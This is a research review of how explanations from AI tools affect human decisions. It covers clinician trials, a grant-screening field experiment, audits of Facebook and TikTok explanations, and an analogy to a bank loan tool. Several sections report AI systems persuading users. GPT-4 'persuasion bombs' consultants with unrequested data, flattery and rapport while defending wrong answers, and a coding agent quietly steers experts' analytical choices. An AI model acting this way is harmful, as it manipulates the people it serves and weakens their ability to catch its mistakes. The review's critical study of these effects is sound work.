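*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, found no significant benefit from explanations. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The results cover many tasks and types of explanation, so they could include some explanations that help and others that harm.

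### More confidence without better decisions

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. Reading the explanation raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further. Their accuracy remained well below the AI's, which they had been told was about 76%, so many were still rejecting correct answers after reading the explanations.

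Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report a similar pattern for rationales, but their experiments used language models instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 acted as users and assessed a statistical model's forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same language models had written the rationales, which put the forecasts and their SHAP values into fluent prose.

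The rationales did not make the simulated users significantly more accurate in any of the five experiments. In one, the researchers replaced some rationales with placebos written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a rationale, 3.95 with the correct rationale and 3.90 with a placebo. This was the only experiment in which adding a rationale clearly raised confidence, although the paper concludes that rationales inflate it. The increase was small, and the result for the placebo was borderline.

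Another of the experiments gives more cause for concern. Lukassen and colleagues falsified the past consumption figures so that they no longer suited the season, which made the model's forecasts unreliable. The simulated users flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no rationale, but only 15% when they saw one. The rationales had described the false figures as if they made sense. A rationale at the bank could likewise describe the shop assistant's high income as a strength when a yearly salary had been entered as a monthly one. The experiment is only indirect evidence about employees, who may be better or worse than language models at noticing an odd number.

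People's preferences are no better a guide to accuracy than their confidence. Bansal and colleagues found that 70% of participants considered the AI useful for beer reviews when it came with human-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only a confidence figure, but accuracy was no better with the explanations. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways of wording an AI's advice on whether claims were true. Participants most liked the wording that offered an alternative framing of the claim, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy. The wording that improved accuracy most ranked in the middle for popularity.

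## Trials with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments on empty and persuasive explanations were laypeople judging unfamiliar material. Clinicians can compare an AI's advice with a scan, lab results and their own diagnosis, so a misleading explanation might fool them less often. Researchers have tested this mainly with written cases (vignettes), in which clinicians diagnose or treat a hypothetical patient presented on a screen.

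### Accurate and biased advice on respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest of these trials in JAMA in 2023. American regulators had called for AI tools to explain their output so that clinicians could catch errors, and the researchers tested whether explanations helped them do so. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. The survey presented nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

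The first two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and the other 231 to see only the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

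Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how the AI changed that percentage, with 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the ranges of effects compatible with the data.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
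| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the loss came from the biased predictions themselves. Heat maps reduced it by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it. The trial makes a full reversal unlikely, but it was not precise enough to rule out a useful benefit.

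If these averages held in practice, a tool without heat maps would do more harm than good once it was biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%). With heat maps, the same calculation gives about one in three, although the trial did not establish that the two figures really differ.

### Why the heat maps gave no warning

The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal the bias. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said they had thought the explanations were obvious, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the patient's condition.

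To catch a wrong prediction using such a map, a doctor has to look at the map, know that it marks what influenced the prediction, see that the marked area is irrelevant, and then discount the prediction. When the model was biased by age, the doctor also had to work out that thin bones are a sign of old age and that the model was treating old age as evidence of pneumonia. A bank employee would face a similar problem if the tool highlighted the address on a payslip because the model was using the address as a proxy for ethnicity.

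The published results do not show which step failed. Jabbour suspected that the problem was comprehension, since clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand such explanations better.

Another possibility is that clinicians pay too little attention to the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians in a simulated intensive care room examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for six patients with sepsis, with advice from an AI. A systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that the physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

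### Wrong advice without an explanation

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study without heat maps, tested 259 clinicians on similar cases. It analysed the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to do harm. The AI had got about nine in ten of these wrong. For these conditions, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. This 12-point drop is close to the 11.3-point drop in the JAMA trial, although the JAMA trial measured diagnosis rather than treatment.

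Another group did not see the harmful predictions and instead read that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy was 55%. Hiding the bad advice did not restore their unaided judgement. They gave no more unnecessary treatments than clinicians without AI, but failed to give a necessary treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent.

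In the best-known study of wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast findings. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
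|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are much larger than the losses in the respiratory studies, partly because Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones. Their gaps therefore include any help from the right suggestions and any difference in difficulty between the mammograms. In the JAMA trial, the equivalent gap between the standard and biased models was 14.2 points.

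*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal where the study appeared, shows that the interface also had a heat map that users could turn off. The study therefore did not test wrong advice alone, though it is often treated as if it did. The follow-up by Jabbour and colleagues is cleaner evidence that a wrong recommendation misleads clinicians even without an explanation.

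### How far experience protects clinicians

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), experience protected readers better. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the cases as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

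Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern by length of training. The wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. The study was too small to test this difference formally.

A small Italian study suggests the opposite. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues showed ten doctors an AI's predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Each doctor reviewed ten patients and saw three explanations of every prediction: a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a diagram of probabilities. The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. The two doctors sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time, while the three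 familiar with it agreed 70 to 80%.

The 86% is the rate at which doctors agreed with all the predictions, both correct and wrong, though Ud Din and colleagues describe it as agreement with the wrong ones. Doctors must still have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, because even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they also accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

That figure is weak evidence against explanations, because Bergomi and colleagues had no group without explanations. They also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of these patients were probably borderline, so a doctor who agreed with the AI was not necessarily making a mistake. The doctors gave no opinion before seeing the prediction, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

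For the bank, these studies support giving difficult files to experienced employees, but not relying on experience as the only safeguard.

### Heat maps, similar cases and opposing evidence

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used heat maps or other feature attributions. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. The results looked much better for clinicians' opinions than for safety, by which the reviewers mean whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice uncritically.

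| Outcome measured | Studies | Share reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety | 6 | 33% |

Even the figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the heat map prompted were wrong.

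*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), the largest experiment on heat maps the reviewers found, collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The researchers drew these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested the format rather than a particular algorithm.

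Ud Din and colleagues consider similar cases and opposing evidence more promising. In a study of 16 readers, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. The reviewers suggest that such explanations make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heat map only illustrates the AI's answer.

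That is plausible, but two studies with 26 participants in total are not enough to establish it, and Cabitza is the first author of both. The reviewers' strongest evidence for explanations by example is a study of 118 people, none of them medical experts, in which counterfactual images did better than heat maps. The reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction, not in diagnosis.

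Examples can also persuade people to follow bad advice. In the *Proto-Caps* evaluation, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the help of scores for the nodule's features, sometimes accompanied by typical example images. These explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and more likely to err when it was wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants agreed with more of the AI's advice when it came with similar cases (76%) than when it came with feature attributions (63%), but this is an improvement only if they still rejected the wrong advice.

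*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that marked an area of a chest X-ray with explanations based on similar past images. The study tested 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* The type of explanation affected both diagnostic performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of the effect, so asking them which type helps will not settle which is better.

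Results are just as mixed beyond imaging. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, identified 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Longer explanations and cognitive load

In one study, 28 clinicians used an AI tool to diagnose breast cancer. The simplest version gave a result without a detailed explanation, and later versions added confidence figures and the tumour's location. Ud Din and colleagues found that these additions made the tool harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but did not change trust. This is the clearest sign of information overload among clinicians, although the added details may also have been distracting or badly designed.

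Few trials directly measure the effort that explanations demand of clinicians. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, clinicians trusted the most thorough explanation most because it followed clinical reasoning, but interviews showed that it also increased their cognitive load. A simpler display that let them check individual lesions helped them notice local errors, and their confidence fell when it exposed one. The explanation clinicians trust most may therefore not be the best one for catching mistakes.

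Bergomi and colleagues used viewing time as a proxy for load, but timed only two doctors. Each spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a decision tree. SHAP was also the most popular format. One of the two looked longer at the patient data when the prediction was wrong, but both agreed with 90% of the predictions, so spending more time doesn't necessarily make doctors more sceptical.

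The kind of text may matter more than its length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each. Some worked alone, and others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. In the table, "Followed wrong advice" means the radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations.

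| Advice | Average length | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with justifications | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

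The list and the step-by-step reasoning were about equally long, so length alone cannot explain why radiologists followed wrong advice much more often with the list. Offering alternative diagnoses was evidently not enough to make them question the first. Each justification on the list supported the diagnosis beside it, whereas the study of ten clinicians presented evidence both for and against.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians correct the AI's mistakes. But the AI was right in one more case out of 20 when it gave reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for much of the reasoning's 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but the researchers found no significant benefit from it when they kept only cases in which all three versions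 were equally right or wrong. Radiologists may also have reached some of the AI's wrong diagnoses on their own.

### What written cases leave out

A survey participant cannot examine the patient, order another test or return an hour later to see whether the treatment is working. Bergomi and colleagues interviewed two doctors, one of whom named the lack of contact with the patient as a limitation. On a ward, this contact gives doctors more chances to discover that the AI is wrong. Responsibility for real patients may also make them more careful, but interruptions and long shifts may leave them less time to check.

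Written cases also contain far more bad advice than a useful tool should give. In the JAMA trial, a biased model gave the advice in half of the AI cases, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography study were wrong. Mistakes would be rarer in practice, but doctors would probably be less suspicious of them.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and contrasts it with trials in real screening programmes. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Readers could have relied too much on the AI and still achieved this gain, and the trial did not test explanations separately.

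Two studies of AI advice with explanations in real clinical work had opposite results. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when an accurate AI showed them heat maps of possible COVID-19 pneumonia. In a study at three centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries better when they used an AI that explained its output in real time. None of the imaging studies in the review measured whether patients fared better, and none followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn to spot a tool's mistakes or gradually stop reading its explanations.

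## Field studies of professionals using language models

Field studies observe people closer to their normal work than surveys do, since clinicians who answer a survey know that no patient depends on their choices. Two field studies examined how professionals respond when a language model justifies its advice. In one, screeners judged real entries to a competition for social ventures. In the other, management consultants questioned GPT-4's answers while working on a business case.

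### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve is a platform that runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose, with up to $1 million in funding. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describe a field experiment in the first round of its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 participants decided which of 48 proposals were good enough to advance, and made 3,002 decisions in total. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned every screener to two of three conditions:

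- no AI
- a black-box recommendation
- a recommendation with a rationale

Of the 228 people, 156 were community screeners, though some press reports call the whole group experienced evaluators. The other 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which does not necessarily make them experts in health.

Lane and colleagues regard GPT-4's rationales as plausible stories that do not reveal how the model reached its verdict.

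The researchers have revised the paper several times, and the results differ between versions. The second version is Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Wright (2026) quotes the newest version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and the technology consultancy Okoone gives that version's main figures in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

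| Version | Effect of AI recommendations | Effect of adding a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 points more rejections | 12 points more agreement on subjective criteria, no difference on objective ones |
| 2025 | 19% more agreement, better decisions | More agreement, no better decisions |
| 2026 | About 75% agreement, compared with 54% without AI; better decisions | More agreement with rejections; decisions no better than without AI |

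The 2026 figures are the most recent for agreement and quality. The split by type of criterion and the mouse-tracking results come from the 2024 version.

People reached GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time without seeing it. This suggests that the recommendations caused roughly 21 points of the 75% agreement, and that the rest would have occurred anyway.

Okoone also reports that evaluators accepted the recommendations 67% of the time overall. That average must include evaluators who never saw them, since two groups at about 75% cannot average 67%. The 19% in the 2025 version is probably in percentage points, because a rise from 54% to 75% would be a relative increase of 39%.

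### Factual and subjective criteria

Screeners used a standard list of criteria, some objective (factual) and others subjective (requiring personal judgement). Adding a rationale did not change how often screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation to pass a proposal, or to fail it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw the recommendation alone. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

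This is likely because people can check facts for themselves. But if a rationale at the bank calls a self-employed applicant's business plan unrealistic, the employee cannot check that judgment, and the rationale gives them an argument they might not have thought of. Because subjective criteria often have no correct answer, the 12 points measure influence rather than overreliance.

Lane and colleagues found in 2025 that people agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and when its judgements on different criteria were consistent. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy if all the judgements depend on the same mistake, such as a misread income. Lane and Boussioux also link the greater reliance to high cognitive load, which would make people more likely to accept a coherent rationale without checking it.

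Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks to see how closely screeners engaged with the recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if the recommendation came with a rationale. On subjective criteria, those who clicked more were instead more likely to agree, particularly with black-box recommendations.

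The researchers did not assign screeners to click more or less, so these results do not show that closer reading caused the overrides. Lane and colleagues suggest that some screeners may have been looking for information to justify overriding the AI. Clicks also cannot show what someone read or thought. A bank that monitors how often employees open the rationales would therefore learn little about whether those employees catch mistakes.

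According to Wright, the newest version concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rejects a wrong recommendation. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that engaged readers overrode the AI more often when they had a rationale. Both could be true if a rationale gives careful readers something to check but leads most people to check less. The 2024 finding also covers all overrides on objective criteria, including mistaken ones.

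In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, usually ended up agreeing with them, and worked no faster as a result.

### Whether the decisions improved

In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, and rationales increased agreement with the AI without further improving decisions. The newest version also finds that rationales increased compliance but not decision quality, but it reports an improvement over unaided screening only for black-box recommendations.

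*When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, APH Networks' excerpt from a Computerworld article, states that people did better when the AI gave no reason. That may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that only the group without rationales significantly outperformed unaided screeners. The difference between the two AI groups could still be small and uncertain, so the safer conclusion is that rationales brought no benefit.

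Okoone reports that rationales changed the kind of mistakes screeners made by making them more willing to reject proposals when GPT-4 recommended rejection. With rationales, screeners advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down substantially more that the experts would have advanced. This change was not visible in the overall agreement rate, which was about 75% with or without a rationale.

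A bank could easily overlook the same effect. Suppose its tool recommends refusing 40 applicants, of whom 25 would default and 15 would repay. Employees follow 60% of these recommendations when the tool gives no rationale and 80% when it does, whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan and default | 10 | 5 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 9 | 12 |

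The bank's records would show five fewer defaults, so the rationales would look like a clear success. The records would not show that the bank had also turned away three more creditworthy applicants, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

They might even be one for the bank, since a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer does. The researchers accept that greater caution could be useful in fraud detection or compliance checks. In the first round of an innovation competition, though, a wrong rejection can eliminate a promising project. The 2025 version also contains some evidence that rationales led to more rejections of unconventional proposals with high potential.

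"Better" here means closer to the verdicts of four human experts. The experiment did not test which proposals would succeed, and the experts could have undervalued unusual ideas. The evidence is also narrower than the number of decisions suggests. Each of the 48 proposals received about 63 decisions on average, so the results for wrong recommendations depend on the subset of proposals that GPT-4 misjudged, and a few unusually convincing rationales could have had a large influence.

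The main finding still fits the laboratory evidence. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that more persuasive rationales did not make people meaningfully more accurate than a prediction alone did.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The screeners received a fixed text, but users in a chat can question the explanation, which should make it easier to find mistakes. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues examined what happens when users do this, and called the result "persuasion bombing".

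Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the study. Seventy-two employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They found that the replies escalated as consultants kept questioning an answer:

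1. GPT-4 first added many statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and openness, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of arguments, combining claims to credibility with further reasoning and attempts to build rapport.

One GPT-4 reply apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. Others told consultants that their assessment was correct, or used "we" as if GPT-4 and the consultant were partners. Language models often give in to users who disagree with them, but here GPT-4 sounded agreeable while still defending its recommendation, sometimes when it was wrong.

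Some reports give the number of participants as 244 and others as 72. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so 244 may be everyone who did the exercise. The findings about pushback concern only people who questioned the model, so 72 is the right number for those findings. If 244 was the whole group, about 70% of the consultants never tried to validate an answer, and the study cannot show how they would have reacted to the tactics.

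### How extra data can persuade

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the first tactic as flooding users with unrequested data and analyses, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own judgement. The extra material makes the answer more persuasive by making it look thorough, and it also takes longer to check.

Suppose the bank employee asks the loan tool whether it used the right income figure. A useful reply would name the payslip and the amount. If the tool instead provides a table of regional incomes, a forecast of interest rates and a summary of similar loans, the employee has three more things to verify and still no answer. Each such reply adds to what the employee must check, so by the earlier calculation of reading effort, a few questions could make the explanation no longer worth checking.

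The employee could also treat the amount of material as evidence. Anyone who gives up at this point will probably accept the recommendation, because the tool has produced many arguments for it and the employee has none ready against it. When a long explanation appears before the employee has asked anything, the employee can skip it and decide based on the file. In a chat, the extra text arrives just when the employee has noticed a possible problem.

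The researchers inferred this effect from the conversations. Walsh's account includes no measure of how much the consultants read, how much effort they felt, or how often pushback led them to accept a wrong answer. Randazzo says people may be "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, which is plausible but still an interpretation.

### Limits of the consultant study

All the consultants did the same exercise with the same model, GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Later models may concede mistakes more readily or defend them more skilfully. The exercise also involved making a recommendation that was open to debate. If a user challenged a simple factual error, such as a wrong income figure, the model might correct it quickly.

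Classifying the tactics required judgement. An apology followed by a corrected calculation could be an attempt to regain trust or an ordinary response to an error. Additional figures could distract a consultant or provide the justification the consultant had asked for. Defending a conclusion is appropriate when the conclusion is right. To identify manipulation, the researchers would have to separate cases where GPT-4 defended correct answers from cases where it defended wrong ones.

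The largest gap is that the pushback has no comparison group. Longer conversations would contain more tactics even if pushback had no effect. If every reply had a 20% chance of including an apology, whatever the user wrote, an apology would appear in 36% of conversations with two replies and 89% of those with ten. A better test would continue the same conversation once with a challenge and once with a neutral request, then compare the replies.

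Human advisers would be another useful comparison, because a colleague who is questioned may also add data and try to be agreeable. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of donations. Language models offered more facts and justified their advice more often than human advisers did. Participants found the models more convincing, but made the same donation decisions with either adviser or with none. Persuasive behaviour therefore does not always change what people do, although choosing a donation is very different from assessing a business.

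Lifshitz told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". If they are, their tactics would resemble a dark pattern, but the tactics could also be an unintended result of training on user approval.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral and academic answers, and having a second AI system criticise the first. Checking outside the chat is the most convincing of these, because a document such as a payslip stays the same when someone questions it. A second language model could share the first one's mistakes.

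### A trial with a 2026 model

No published field study appears to have repeated either experiment with a 2026 model. The closest evidence is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour working on an invented case with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. They assessed whether an advisory service had made a cooperative's farms more productive and recommended whether to expand or end it.

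The analysis included four choices between two defensible options, such as how to measure productivity. For each, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect.

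A coin flip also decided whether the agent favoured expanding or ending the service. This shifted the final recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Much of the agent's influence may therefore have come through the earlier choices of method. At the bank, an employee might resist a recommendation to refuse an applicant but accept the tool's suggestion to average income over three bad months, which makes refusal look like the obvious result.

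When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A bank that asks employees to write down their reasons could not assume that well-argued notes show independent judgement, since the arguments may come from the tool.

The agent also improved the work in other ways. Serious errors in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Removing the agent to protect people's independence would therefore lead to many more serious errors and slower work.

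Both options in each choice were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake and the trial could not measure overreliance. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Because the agent always argued for its preference, the trial cannot separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of the preference itself. Participants may also have gone along with the agent because it was writing the code and disagreeing would have meant more work.

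## Audits and legal cases from systems in use

In experiments, researchers know which explanations are wrong because they wrote or selected them. Outsiders studying a product on the market usually see only the explanation and need another way to check it. Auditors have checked explanations on Facebook and TikTok by arranging to know some of the facts in advance. They could show that an explanation left out a reason or stated something untrue, but not that anyone meant to mislead. The best evidence of intent comes from a criminal case about medical software, in which American prosecutors obtained the company's emails.

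### Incomplete explanations on Facebook

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an advertisement to get an explanation. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested these explanations by buying advertisements themselves, so they knew which audience they had requested. They recruited 35 people, mainly through colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded every advertisement and its explanation. The researchers targeted these people with advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant, producing 254 explanations to check.

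A typical explanation named one attribute, such as an interest in electronic music, as "one reason" for the advertisement, then added that there "may be other reasons", such as the user's age or location. The table shows the main tests, and some campaigns counted towards more than one.

| What the researchers requested | Campaigns | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|
| People with two or three particular attributes | 79 | Only one attribute, every time |
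| People with two attributes of the same type, one more common than the other | 23 | The more common attribute, every time |
| People on a contact list, with no location chosen | 65 | A location as a possible reason, every time |
| People without a particular attribute | 3 | No mention of the exclusion |
| People with an attribute supplied by a data broker | 3 | The broker's name but not the attribute |

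All the explanations in the first test were incomplete, although users could tell from the words "one reason" that there could be more. The choice of which attribute to show is more troubling because advertisers could exploit it. When the researchers requested people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation included only video games, the more common interest. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

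The same rule would work badly at the bank. Suppose the tool refuses applicants who both have existing debt and live in a flagged postal code. Of every 100 applicants, 70 have debt and 5 live in a flagged postal code. The rule would give the more common factor, "existing debt", as the explanation, even though most applicants with debt are not refused.

Andreou and colleagues ran 65 campaigns without choosing a location, but the explanations for all of them still listed one as a possible targeting attribute. They call such explanations misleading because the advertiser did not use the attribute. They call an explanation incorrect if it states that the advertiser did use it. They do not believe that Facebook intended this, and suspect that its software added the user's current location whenever the advertiser left the setting blank.

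A separate Facebook page listed the attributes the company had inferred about each user but left out those that came from data brokers. A Facebook representative said the omission was deliberate because the company had not collected that data itself. This does not prove that Facebook intended to deceive users. About 97% of the page's explanations also failed to identify the specific action behind an inferred interest, such as which page the user had liked.

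Only 14 people received the researchers' own advertisements, too few to estimate how often Facebook users in general saw misleading explanations. Still, the audit found at least one incomplete explanation, which is enough to show that the explanations were not reliably complete. They also covered only the advertiser's choices and left out the auction in which Facebook decided which of many competing advertisements to display. Andreou and colleagues acknowledge that describing the whole process could overwhelm users, and that a full list of attributes might be more useful to a regulator looking for discrimination than to a curious user.

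Since 2018, Facebook's parent company, Meta, has moved towards letting AI find the audience for an advertisement. Even a complete list of the advertiser's settings would therefore probably explain less about who sees the advertisement than it did then. Social Media Today still described Meta's explanations as generic insight into some of the possible reasons a user sees an advertisement when TikTok launched a similar feature.

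### A false reason on TikTok

TikTok (2022) introduced "Why this video" to help users understand why it had recommended a video. They open the sharing menu and tap a question mark to see a list of reasons. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these reasons with automated accounts. The researchers controlled everything the accounts did, so they could tell whether a statement about an account's behaviour was true.

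TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. The statement was false, which makes this a stronger finding than an omission. According to Social Media Today, the feature does say that the reasons "may include" those listed. That wording leaves open whether a comment influenced the recommendation, but the explanation still states that the user commented on similar videos.

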